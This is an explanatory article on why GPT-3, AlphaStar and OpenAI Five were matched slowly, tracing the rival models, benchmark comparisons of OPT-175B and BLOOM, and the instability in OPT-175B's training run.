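# Frontier AI breakthroughs that were replicated slowly or not at all

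## What counts as replicating an AI system

Other developers usually match a laboratory's new result in artificial intelligence (AI) within months. This lag can be measured for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some developers keep their best models on their own servers and sell access, while others publish "open-weight" models that anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), estimates that the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026 matched a level that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. By these figures, a technical lead in AI lasts between two and six months.

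A few famous AI results were not replicated quickly. OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and no other company released a deliberate copy of similar quality for almost two years. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, and outsiders have openly rebuilt only part of it. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions of the game Dota 2 the same year, has no known open copy. Any explanation of why these systems were not copied sooner depends on what counts as a copy. Part of the contrast with today's quick matches comes from judging them by different tests.

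### How developers make such systems

All three systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for a given input. The weights start out random and are set by training, in which a program runs the network on some examples, measures the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the system without repeating the training, so it matters a great deal whether a developer publishes them.

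Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Researchers also measure it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,600 petaflop/s-days.

For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the error measures how poorly the network predicted the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning is further training that makes a base model follow requests. The 2020 version of GPT-3 was a base model, so the fair comparison is with other base models.

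Game-playing agents are trained mostly by reinforcement learning. The network chooses actions, the game returns a reward such as a win or a loss, and training makes the choices that preceded high rewards more likely. The agent usually plays against copies or past versions of itself, which is called self-play.

### Three results that others were slow to copy

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Adapting a language model to a new task had typically required further training on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put a few worked examples, typically 10 to 100, in the text they gave the model, and did not change its weights. With this "few-shot" method, GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the general-knowledge questions in a test called TriviaQA, compared with 68.0% for an earlier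 system that was trained for the task and used a document search engine. GPT-3 did worse on other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The result was important because Brown and colleagues trained eight models of increasing size and found that performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size, which suggested that even larger models would do better.

AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which each player runs an economy and commands hundreds of units while seeing only part of the map. At each step the agent has roughly 10^26 possible actions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues entered it anonymously on the game's official servers, where it rated above 99.8% of ranked human players with each of the game's three races (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). It played under limits on its speed and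 its view of the map that a professional player had approved. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the agent was the first AI to reach the highest league of a major esport while playing the full game. It trained first by imitating human games, then by playing in a large league of competing agents.

Dota 2 pits two teams of five against each other for about 45 minutes. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none in a best-of-three match. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system was then opened to the public and won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That rate is somewhat inflated because it counts as wins the 3,140 games that human players abandoned. The agent also played a narrower version of the game, with only 17 of the 117 playable characters, and hand-written rules controlled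 some decisions, such as the order of purchases. The result mattered chiefly because it needed no new principle of learning, only existing self-play methods run for ten months at a scale that nobody had tried before.

### Replication and emulation

A replication is an independent rebuild of a published system that aims for the same performance using essentially the same method. An emulation reaches the same capability with a different system that its makers did not intend as a copy. The academic literature on experiments makes a similar distinction. In *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024), "direct replicability" means that a new team keeps an experiment's hypothesis and design and changes only the implementation, while "conceptual replicability" means testing the same hypothesis with a new design. The parallel is loose, because a company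 that emulates a rival's model is usually trying to build a product rather than test a hypothesis.

Ben Cottier used a stricter definition in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 survey of GPT-3 and eight similar models. A replication must start from random weights, have an architecture identical to the original's, and score within 2% of it on the same benchmarks (standard tests). The survey distinguishes replication from incremental research, where a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better system, and from multiple discovery, where two groups arrive at the same idea independently. Cottier knew of only one successful replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, but found nine GPT-3-like models that incremental research had produced before it. Cottier concedes that the 2% threshold is somewhat arbitrary,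 and OPT-175B only just met it, with accuracy about 2% below GPT-3's on average over 14 benchmarks.

Both replications and emulations can be open or closed. A replication is open if outsiders can obtain its code and trained weights. If it is closed, the public has only the maker's description and test results. Some releases are more open than others. Researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights of OPT-175B, while anyone could download those of BLOOM, a model from the BigScience collaboration. Downloadable weights alone do not make a model fully open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Users can run and modify such a model but could not rebuild it from what the developer released.

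### How the test of matching changes the lag

The replication lag is the time from the first public report of a result to the first system that matches it, according to a stated test. The test matters most, since different tests give very different lags for the same result.

Whether a model is the same size as the original is the easiest test of replication to apply, but the least informative. A model with 175 billion weights, as many as GPT-3, can perform poorly if its training was short or its data was bad. The test also excludes smaller models that perform just as well. Rethink Priorities estimates that later findings on how to balance model size against the amount of training text cut the compute needed to match GPT-3's performance by a factor of about three.

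Equal benchmark scores are a better test, but the measured lag depends on how "equal" is defined. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and it found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as equal unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag on the same data was six months.

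Scores can also misrepresent how useful a model is. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, according to Epoch AI, plausibly because the developers of open-weight models tune them more for public tests. The gap also varies with the task. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer lag in computer security than the four-month average for general ability.

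The lag is longest when replication requires weights that anyone can download, and for GPT-3 the lag varies widely with the definition. By Rethink Priorities' dates, DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper but published nothing about it for another year, so an outsider would have put the lag at 19 months. OPT-175B came 23 months after the paper. In mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after the paper, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could yet freely download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

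Raschka's 93 days belong with the shorter of these figures because Raschka compared only scores, regardless of method, and so measured emulation. The nearest equivalent for GPT-3 is the seven or nineteen months to Gopher, rather than the 23 months to a deliberate copy. Using the same test for both resolves some of the puzzle but not all of it, because Gopher's weights stayed private, whereas Raschka's figures are for models that anyone can download.

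The date from which to measure the lag is also uncertain. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months after it could have been ready, and a lag measured from publication leaves out that time. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept private.

Game agents raise a further difficulty because they are tested against human opponents. Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar on the servers of the game's publisher, Blizzard, against players who had agreed to take part, and OpenAI Five's central result was a match against one professional team, OG. Someone rebuilding either agent cannot download its test. The games also change, so a copy that plays a later version is playing a slightly different game. Dota 2's publisher, Valve, periodically releases versions with altered rules, and OpenAI moved its agent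 to one of them only eight days before the match with OG.

### What a rebuilder needs

To rebuild a published system, a team needs the method, working code, the data or game environment, computing power, skilled people and a reason to do it. A research paper normally supplies the method, parts of the code and of the data or environment, and little of the rest.

Papers from this period described their methods in detail. Brown and colleagues gave the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) for all eight of their models. Rethink Priorities found details of this kind in every case it studied, and estimates that full disclosure of such settings saves a copier about 8% of the total compute, with a plausible range of 1 to 20%. Even so, a reader often can't tell which parts of a published method were necessary. Berner and colleagues acknowledge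 that they fixed many details of OpenAI Five, "even some large ones", for historical reasons or after only preliminary tests.

Developers of GPT-3-like models published their training code, datasets and finished weights much less often than their methods. The AlphaStar paper came with pseudocode, an outline of the program's logic that a computer cannot run. Rethink Priorities estimates that the lack of open code added about two months to the volunteer collective EleutherAI's own attempt at a GPT-3-like model, and about two weeks to Meta's. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) puts a written description alone at the bottom of its scale of reproducibility. Writing new code from such a description is slow, and few researchers have studied it. The main example of such research in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) is Edward Raff's attempt,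 published in 2019, to reimplement 255 papers.

Data falls somewhere in between. The GPT-3 paper lists five sources and their shares of the training mix: 60% filtered web pages, 22% a second web collection, and the rest books and Wikipedia. It describes the books only as "two internet-based books corpora", which is too vague for anyone to assemble the same set. DeepMind could more easily point others to AlphaStar's data, because it used 971,000 human games from a public collection. But a game agent's larger requirement is a version of the game that can run many matches at once. DeepMind ran 16,000 simultaneous StarCraft II matches for every agent in training.

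A paper can report how much computing power a system used, but a team replicating the system has to supply its own, along with most of the skill. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop where one participant compared work on the scale of GPT-3 to experiments at large particle accelerators, which need many people with different backgrounds. Separate teams have to run the experiments, maintain the machines, develop the algorithms and check the model for faults.

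A paper gives people part of a reason to rebuild an AI system by showing that it can be built and is worth having. But someone must still prefer rebuilding it to alternatives such as paying for access to the original, building something better, or working on another problem.

### Three possible explanations

Three explanations for the slow cases follow from this list. The first is cost, because few organisations could afford the computing power that these systems required. The second is tacit knowledge, which practitioners have but papers and code do not convey. Without it, a well-funded team may still get a worse result. The third is weak incentives, because those who could have copied a system had too little to gain from doing so.

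## How long others took to match GPT-3

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 but did not release the model's weights. Outsiders could apply to use GPT-3 through an API, a service that runs the model on its owner's machines and returns only the output. Anyone who wanted to inspect or modify such a model had to train one. Outsiders waited two years to obtain the weights of a comparable model, which is the delay people often cite, but well-funded laboratories matched GPT-3's capability sooner. After DeepMind trained Gopher, companies in South Korea, Israel, China and the United States announced rivals to GPT-3 during 2021.

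| Test of matching | First system to pass | Date | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better scores on a wide range of tasks, from the end of training | Gopher | December 2020 | 7 |
| As many parameters in a similar design, from publication | PanGu-α | April 2021 | 11 |
| Better scores on a wide range of tasks, from publication | Gopher | December 2021 | 19 |
| A deliberate copy with scores within about 2% | OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 |
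| GPT-3's size, with weights that anyone can download | BLOOM | July 2022 | 26 |
| Clearly better scores, with weights that anyone can download | None by mid-November 2022 | | More than 29 |

### DeepMind's unpublished model

DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that the run took 920 hours on 4,096 of Google's TPU chips. Gopher had 1.6 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and trained on the same number of tokens, 300 billion, so it needed at least 1.6 times the compute.

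Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with the best published result from any language model on 124 tasks, and Gopher scored higher on 100 of them. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Gopher got 60.0% right and GPT-3 got 43.9%. On a high-school reading test, Gopher scored 71.6% and GPT-3 scored 46.8%. Gopher's advantage was smaller in mathematics and common-sense reasoning, where it sometimes fell behind other models. The breadth of the comparison matters because a single benchmark can give a misleading estimate of the lag. UnifiedQA, which had only 11 billion parameters but was tuned to answer questions, scored 48.9% on MMLU in 2020, so GPT-3 never led on that test.

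Gopher was an emulation of GPT-3, since DeepMind assembled its own training text and changed parts of the network, such as how it represents the positions of words. Books made up 27% of DeepMind's training text, compared with 16% of OpenAI's. DeepMind also had a head start. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up its language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019. GPT-3 then gave the work "an organizational push". A laboratory starting from scratch in May 2020 would probably have needed longer than seven months.

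The Gopher paper appeared in December 2021. Rethink Priorities estimates that it could have been ready nine months earlier, and attributes the delay partly to a wish to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Meanwhile, outsiders underestimated how far the technology had come. In September 2021, 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score by any model would be 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Gopher scored 60.0%, about halfway between the two, so the forecasters expected that score around the end of 2022, two years after DeepMind's model could have reached it.

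It is harder to tell whether the secrecy slowed DeepMind's rivals. Cottier thinks it slowed them significantly, partly because the Gopher paper contained practical lessons about training at this scale, but he gives no precise estimate. The delay probably deprived other developers of some know-how but had little effect on their motivation, since GPT-3 had already convinced them that large models were worth building. Cottier counts five other models of GPT-3's class that became public before Gopher did.

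### The rivals of 2021

In April 2021, Huawei and several Chinese partners became the first to publish a model similar in design to GPT-3 but with more parameters. Their model, PanGu-α, has 207 billion. Like GPT-3, it is "dense", meaning it uses all its weights for every token. Some "sparse" models have trillions of parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token, so their size is not comparable with GPT-3's.

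PanGu-α shows why size is a poor test. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *PanGu-α*, reported few-shot results only for smaller versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters, so there is no direct evidence that the largest model matched GPT-3. It almost certainly did not, because it had used only an estimated one-sixth of GPT-3's training compute. It had trained on about 40 billion tokens, which gives 5 × 10^22 FLOP under the common rule of six operations per parameter per token. Five months later, researchers at the South Korean internet company Naver still described the largest model's training as ongoing.

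Naver announced HyperCLOVA, a model with 204 billion parameters, in May 2021. Very little public evidence exists about this full-sized version. That September, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim et al., 2021) reported tests of versions with up to 82 billion parameters, mainly on Korean tasks. The largest set new records for few-shot learning in Korean, but as tested it had used only about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. Cottier estimated a 50% chance that the full-sized model was at least as capable as GPT-3.

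Jurassic-1 is easier to judge because it works in English and is almost exactly GPT-3's size, with 178 billion parameters. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released it through an API in August 2021. Rae and colleagues note that Jurassic-1 had generally outperformed GPT-3 at predicting text. If that narrower test is enough, the public lag was 15 months, four months shorter than the wait for the Gopher paper.

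In October 2021 Microsoft and the chip company NVIDIA announced Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. It scored slightly higher than Gopher on three common-sense tests, but its 47.9% on the high-school reading test was only about one point more than GPT-3's score. The Chinese companies Inspur and Baidu also announced models larger than GPT-3 before the end of the year. Cottier inferred from their training compute, not from a direct comparison, that both were about as capable in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English.

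By the end of 2021, several companies could build a model comparable to GPT-3, and at least one had built a much better one. But this did little to help researchers who wanted to examine the weights. Rethink Priorities found that none of the nine GPT-3-like models that preceded OPT-175B had widely available weights.

### When outsiders could get the weights

In February 2022, more than 20 months after the GPT-3 paper, the volunteer collective EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) believed it was the largest dense model of its type with public weights, and found in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that it gained far more from five worked examples than GPT-3 models of similar size did. It was the closest model to GPT-3 that the public could download, but it had only about a ninth as many parameters as the full GPT-3 and was less capable. EleutherAI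 had hoped to replicate GPT-3 itself but could not get enough computing power.

Meta published OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, in May 2022. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) call replicating GPT-3 their primary goal. They took most of their settings from the GPT-3 paper, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training. Meta openly released versions with up to 66 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industrial research laboratories could apply for the full model, but the licence prohibited commercial use, so start-ups could not build products on it. Rethink Priorities estimates that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get access on these terms.

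BigScience's BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, removed that barrier in July 2022. The wait for a model that met the tests of size and access had lasted 26 months. BLOOM still did not meet the test of capability, because it did markedly worse than GPT-3 in English.

The strongest candidate of 2022 was GLM-130B, which a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing announced in August. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) wanted an open model "at least as good as GPT-3" that worked in both English and Chinese. They trained it from 6 May to 3 July 2022 on 400 billion tokens, split about equally between the two languages. Training took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP by the six-operations rule, almost exactly as much as GPT-3.

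GLM-130B outscored GPT-3 on several English tests, but the results don't clearly show that it was the better model. Its lead on MMLU was 0.9 percentage points. Its lead on 24 tasks from the BIG-bench test suite shrank when the models were given worked examples. Averaging the per-task scores that Zeng and colleagues list gives GLM-130B about 13 points and GPT-3 about 4 with no examples, and about 15 and 13 with three. The two models were close at learning from examples, the ability that had made GPT-3 famous. Also, 5% of GLM-130B's training tokens came from tasks written as instructions, so it was not a pure base model.

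The sources also conflict on who could download GLM-130B. Zeng and colleagues describe the weights as publicly accessible, but in October 2022 Cottier found that users had to fill in an application form much like Meta's. In one place, the summary of Cottier's survey lists the model as open to anyone, and in another it lists the model as requiring approval.

In mid-November 2022, Cottier judged that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. That is reasonable, but it depends on the word "uncontroversially" and on treating this application form as a barrier to free download. A reader who trusted the published scores and ignored the form would put the lag at 26 months.

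In February 2023, 33 months after the GPT-3 paper, Meta announced a family of models called LLaMA. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version scored higher than GPT-3 on most benchmarks. This version had less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters but trained on about a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-3. By the six-operations rule, it needed only about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. Meta again restricted the weights to approved researchers, but in early March someone posted them online without permission, making them available to anyone. LLaMA was the first model to give the public better performance than GPT-3's, but it was an emulation, and it succeeded by abandoning GPT-3's balance of size and data.

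### Who built these models

Cottier searched for every public dense language model up to September 2022 trained with at least 10^23 FLOP of compute, and found 12 besides GPT-3. This threshold measures effort, which does not guarantee quality. LaMDA-PT, a Google model, meets it but probably performed worse than GPT-3, while GPT-NeoX-20B narrowly misses it.

Rethink Priorities is 85% confident that the only developers to produce such models in the two years after GPT-3 were companies that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, working either by themselves or in partnership with a university, a state body or both. Its survey found no case in which a university, a volunteer group or a government laboratory had produced one alone.

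In these partnerships, governments mostly contributed computing power. French research agencies gave BigScience time on a public supercomputer, while Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led much of BLOOM's development. Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Chinese government sponsors, helped build PanGu-α and supplied computing power for Baidu's model.

The Tsinghua group relied on a company instead. When the group conceived GLM-130B in December 2021, it could not find an organisation willing to pay for such a large model and let the group give it away. It spent the next few months testing its code on borrowed machines. On 26 April 2022 the start-up Zhipu.AI agreed to provide 96 servers with eight processors each, and training began ten days later.

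### Why most of them did not copy GPT-3

Apart from Meta, most of these developers wanted something that an exact copy of GPT-3 would not have given them, most obviously better performance in another language. Kim and colleagues point out that English made up about 93% of GPT-3's training data, and Korean less than 0.02% of its characters, so an exact copy would have been nearly useless for Naver's Korean services. Huawei and its partners likewise built PanGu-α because GPT-3 was mainly an English model and access to it was limited.

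Other developers had practical reasons to change the design. Zeng and colleagues chose 130 billion parameters, rather than GPT-3's 175 billion, because that was the most they could fit on a single server with eight 40-gigabyte processors, and they wanted more people to be able to run the model. AI21 Labs gave Jurassic-1 a larger token vocabulary, which also distinguished its product from OpenAI's. Cottier suggests that researchers also had reason to change something because a novel result attracts more attention than a copy and is easier to publish.

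An exact copy also preserves the original's mistakes. In March 2022 DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The OPT paper acknowledges that many large models may therefore be under-trained. OPT's developers still had a good reason to copy GPT-3, because researchers could not study its internal workings through an API but could study a close replica instead. This reason applied only to an organisation that wanted to give its model to researchers and could afford to train it.

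Meta worked quickly once it decided to copy GPT-3. Cottier estimates that the OPT-175B project took 78 days from start to finished model, compared with 92 days for GPT-3. The Tsinghua group needed about seven months, including its search for a sponsor. Both teams had advantages OpenAI had lacked, such as more efficient chips and published software for spreading a large model across many processors. Even if Meta spent several months on testing and writing, more than half of the 23-month lag had passed before its project began.

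Google was also late to start, although it had fewer obstacles than most. It published PaLM, its first model that was clearly better than GPT-3, in April 2022. Rethink Priorities concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power they needed when GPT-3 appeared, and lacked only the conviction that much larger language models would be worth the expense. Their delay therefore came more from slowness to commit to larger models than from the difficulty of building GPT-3.

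## How far OPT-175B and BLOOM fell short, and why

Meta's OPT-175B and BigScience's BLOOM gave researchers two models of GPT-3's size. Both were closer to GPT-3 in measured performance than their early reputation for being much worse suggested. OPT-175B came close to GPT-3's published scores, and BLOOM trailed OPT-175B in English. Most of the gap that users noticed was with a newer, instruction-tuned OpenAI model.

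### OPT-175B against GPT-3's published scores

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard language tasks, such as choosing the right ending for a story, using prompts (the text given to the model) from the GPT-3 paper. When the prompt contained no worked examples, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks and did better on one, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On three other tasks both models behaved erratically, probably because the test sets were small, in one case only 56 questions. Zhang and colleagues report that OPT-175B did worse on three tasks but name only two, a set of hard science questions called ARC Challenge and a reading test called MultiRC. The counts add up to 16 only if the correct number is two.

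Cottier's estimate of a 2% shortfall leaves out two of these tasks, MultiRC and the word-meaning test. Zhang and colleagues had excluded both from their averages because each seemed to systematically favour one of the two models.

Results with worked examples matter more, since learning from examples had made GPT-3 famous. Zhang and colleagues call the average performance on these tests similar in their text, but write in a chart caption that OPT "lags behind" GPT-3. Both descriptions would fit a small deficit.

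A deficit of this size is hard to measure, as the MultiRC results show. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-3 on MultiRC through OpenAI's API and could not reproduce OpenAI's published score. They concluded that the two teams had probably run the test differently. Differences in testing may therefore explain at least part of OPT-175B's shortfall on MultiRC. The same problem could affect the other tasks, because Meta compared scores from its own test program with those in OpenAI's paper.

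### An independent comparison

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by testing 30 models on 16 core tasks with the same prompts for each model, normally including five worked examples. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 18% of these tasks. The 30 models included OPT-175B, BLOOM and "davinci", the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without instruction tuning that OpenAI offered through its API.

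HELM ranks models by win rate, which is the chance that a model is more accurate than a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. A rate of 50% is average. The measure ignores the size of each win and depends on which other models are included.

OPT-175B, BLOOM and davinci were all among the ten most accurate models on HELM, each with a win rate above 55%. OPT-175B was the most accurate open model, while BLOOM was near the bottom of the ten. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) interpret these results as placing BLOOM roughly level with davinci and behind OPT-175B. If they are right, OPT-175B did at least as well on HELM as davinci, the model it copied. BLOOM would also be closer to GPT-3 in English than its reputation for being markedly worse implies. Le Scao and colleagues built BLOOM and had reason to read the results generously, but their interpretation is consistent with Liang and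 colleagues' ranking.

Some individual results also favour the copies. On a set of reasoning puzzles written in ordinary English, OPT-175B scored 29.4%, higher than davinci and all but one of the other text models. OPT-175B and BLOOM were also among the five models that best predicted the next piece of text in three large collections, and davinci was not. Part of OPT-175B's training data came from one of these collections, the Pile, so the model's good result there means less.

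OPT-175B identified toxic comments correctly only 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Liang and colleagues found that on most tasks the best open model came within about five percentage points of the best model overall. The gap was larger on tests of factual knowledge, such as the MMLU exams, and on ranking documents by relevance to a query.

The choice of prompt often changed a score by much more than 2%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, OPT-175B scored 79.1% when it rated each possible answer separately and 30.2% when the prompt listed all the answers together. On one question-answering task, davinci scored 0.38, 0.61 or 0.64 out of 1 depending on which worked examples the prompt contained. One change of wording cut BLOOM's accuracy on the same task from around 60% to 8.5%. Because scores varied this much with the prompt, nobody can say with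 confidence whether OPT-175B or the original GPT-3 was the better base model.

### How much of the gap came from instruction tuning

By 2022, people often used the name "GPT-3" for OpenAI's newer models as well. One of these, the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, was the most accurate model in HELM, with a win rate above 90%. OPT-175B and BLOOM did much worse, but so did davinci, the original GPT-3 model.

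On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, text-davinci-002 scored 62.0%, and no other model scored above 36.2%. On the reasoning puzzles, it scored 65.1%, and the next-best text model, OPT-175B, scored 29.4%. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it scored 89.5%, and only two other models exceeded 40%. Neither was davinci, OpenAI's untuned GPT-3 from 2020. Davinci therefore trailed text-davinci-002 by at least 25, 35 and 49 percentage points on these three tests, and an exact copy of it would have trailed by just as much.

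Instruction tuning was probably not the only difference between the two OpenAI models, since OpenAI published little about how it made text-davinci-002. Anthropic's model provides better evidence for the effect of tuning. With 52 billion parameters, it ranked third in HELM, just behind Microsoft and NVIDIA's untuned model with 530 billion. Of the models compared, Liang and colleagues classed only Anthropic's model, text-davinci-002 and some much smaller OpenAI models as instruction-tuned.

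The lack of tuning was also obvious in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that when a user gave OPT-175B a direct instruction, it tended to write a dialogue beginning with the instruction instead of carrying it out. It also tended to repeat itself and get stuck in loops. Someone who had just used text-davinci-002 would reasonably have thought OPT-175B much weaker, even though base models in general have the same problem with instructions.

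Tuned versions of the open models narrowed the gap but did not close it. BigScience tuned BLOOM on 83 public datasets to make BLOOMZ, which did much better than BLOOM on new tasks without worked examples. Meta made a similar version of OPT called OPT-IML. Both remained much worse than OpenAI's tuned models, according to Jingfeng Yang's essay *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023). Comparing the tuned models does not show whether the open base models were weaker or OpenAI's tuning was better.

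### Whether the copies "failed"

Yang judges that every public model had failed "to some extent", defining failure as not matching the performance in the original GPT-3 paper with a model of similar or larger size. Yang doubts claims that OPT-175B and GLM-130B matched GPT-3, because both teams tested fewer kinds of task than OpenAI had.

By this definition OPT-175B failed only narrowly, since its average was about 2% lower and the measurements were uncertain by more than that. Yang also cites users' experience and HELM to show that OpenAI's API gave much better results than the open models, but those results came from OpenAI's newer, tuned models. Yang acknowledges that tuning might explain some of the difference, but points out that OPT-IML and BLOOMZ, which were also tuned, performed poorly. That is a reasonable reply, but it does not show that the base models were much worse than the GPT-3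 of 2020.

Cottier had counted OPT-175B as the one successful replication of GPT-3, but he later wrote that he would probably not do so if he were starting his survey again.

OPT-175B had the same number of parameters as GPT-3, was trained on the same amount of text and came out two years later, so even a small deficit needs an explanation. BLOOM was trained on more text than GPT-3 and still did no better in English. The table lists the main suspected causes, most of them from Yang's essay. The evidence for them varies greatly.

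| Suspected cause | Model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An extra normalisation step | BLOOM | Experiments on small models found that it did harm |
| The float16 number format | OPT-175B | Trial runs for BLOOM linked it to instability, but no test isolated its effect on quality |
| Changes to the settings during training | OPT-175B | Conjecture |
| Weaker filtering of web pages | Both | Conjecture |
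| Duplicate documents | OPT-175B | Conjecture |
| Less English text | BLOOM | Likely from the amounts involved, but nobody trained an English-only BLOOM of the same size |

### OPT-175B's training run

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 NVIDIA A100 processors and published the engineers' logbook. The logbook has 114 pages and covers 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, according to Glenn Lockwood's summary page *OPT-175B*. Lockwood estimates that the processors were doing useful work for 52% to 59% of this time. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because the estimate treats the run's top speed as its normal speed.

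Hardware failures caused many of the interruptions. Engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that it restarted automatically at least 70 more times. Meta replaced over 100 machines in two months, while the run needed only 124 at a time, assuming each held eight processors. BLOOM's run, on 384 A100s, had one or two processor failures a week. Per hour of processor time, hardware problems stopped OPT-175B's training roughly three to five times as often as processors failed in BLOOM's.

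These failures delayed Meta but probably did little harm to the model. The training program regularly saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and other settings, and engineers resumed from the latest checkpoint after a failure. The training itself also kept going wrong, which was a more serious problem.

During training, a language model's prediction error normally falls quickly at first and then slowly. Sometimes it suddenly jumps, which engineers call a loss spike. The model may recover within a few steps, or the error may keep rising until the run is useless, which is called divergence. OPT-175B diverged repeatedly. Shortly before it did, the numbers in the network's last layer grew very large and a safeguard in the arithmetic failed.

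Meta needed that safeguard because it stored the model's weights in float16, which saves memory and time by using only 16 bits for each number. Five of these bits set the number's scale, so the largest value that float16 can hold is 65,504, and anything smaller than about 0.00000006 becomes zero. Many of the corrections that a network learns from are that small. The training program therefore multiplies the error by a large factor before it calculates the corrections, then divides the corrections by the same factor. If a number becomes too large for the format, the program skips the step and reduces the factor. In OPT-175B's bad episodes, the factor fell towards zero, so it no longer kept the small corrections from becoming zero, and the model could not learn properly.

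An alternative called bfloat16 also uses 16 bits but gives eight of them to the scale. It can hold numbers up to about 10^38, as ordinary 32-bit numbers can, but with fewer exact digits than float16. A spike is therefore much less likely to exceed its range. Yang suggests that float16 was one reason for OPT-175B's instability. This is plausible, but float16 alone cannot explain why OPT-175B was worse than GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's older V100 processors, which have no bfloat16, so GPT-3 succeeded with float16.

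The learning rate may have mattered more. Here Meta departed from the GPT-3 paper and set OPT-175B's peak rate at twice GPT-3's.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.00006 | 0.00012 | 0.00006 |
| Tokens per training step, at most | 3.2 million | 2 million | 4.2 million |
| Number format | float16 | float16 | bfloat16 |
| Text collected, in tokens | 500 billion | 180 billion | 341 billion |
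| Text read in training, in tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 366 billion |

Developers usually give larger models lower learning rates, because large steps are more likely to make them diverge. OPT-175B also broke this pattern, with a higher peak rate than the 0.00008 Meta used for its own 66-billion-parameter version. BLOOM used the same peak rate as GPT-3 and had only one spike. The high learning rate is therefore a plausible cause of OPT-175B's instability, but the runs differed in too many other ways to be sure.

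When the run diverged, Meta's main remedy was to go back to a checkpoint from before the trouble and continue with a lower learning rate. Engineers chose checkpoints where the protective factor was still at least 1 and after which the large numbers in the last layer would shrink. The learning rate was supposed to rise over the first 2,000 steps and then decline steadily to a tenth of its peak, but it followed a jagged path because the engineers adjusted it as they went along.

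Early in the run, Meta also lowered its limit on the size of gradients from 1.0 to 0.3, and Zhang and colleagues report that this helped with stability. A gradient is a list of how strongly a small change to each weight would affect the error. If its overall size exceeds the limit, the program shrinks it to that limit so that one unusual batch of text doesn't change the weights too much.

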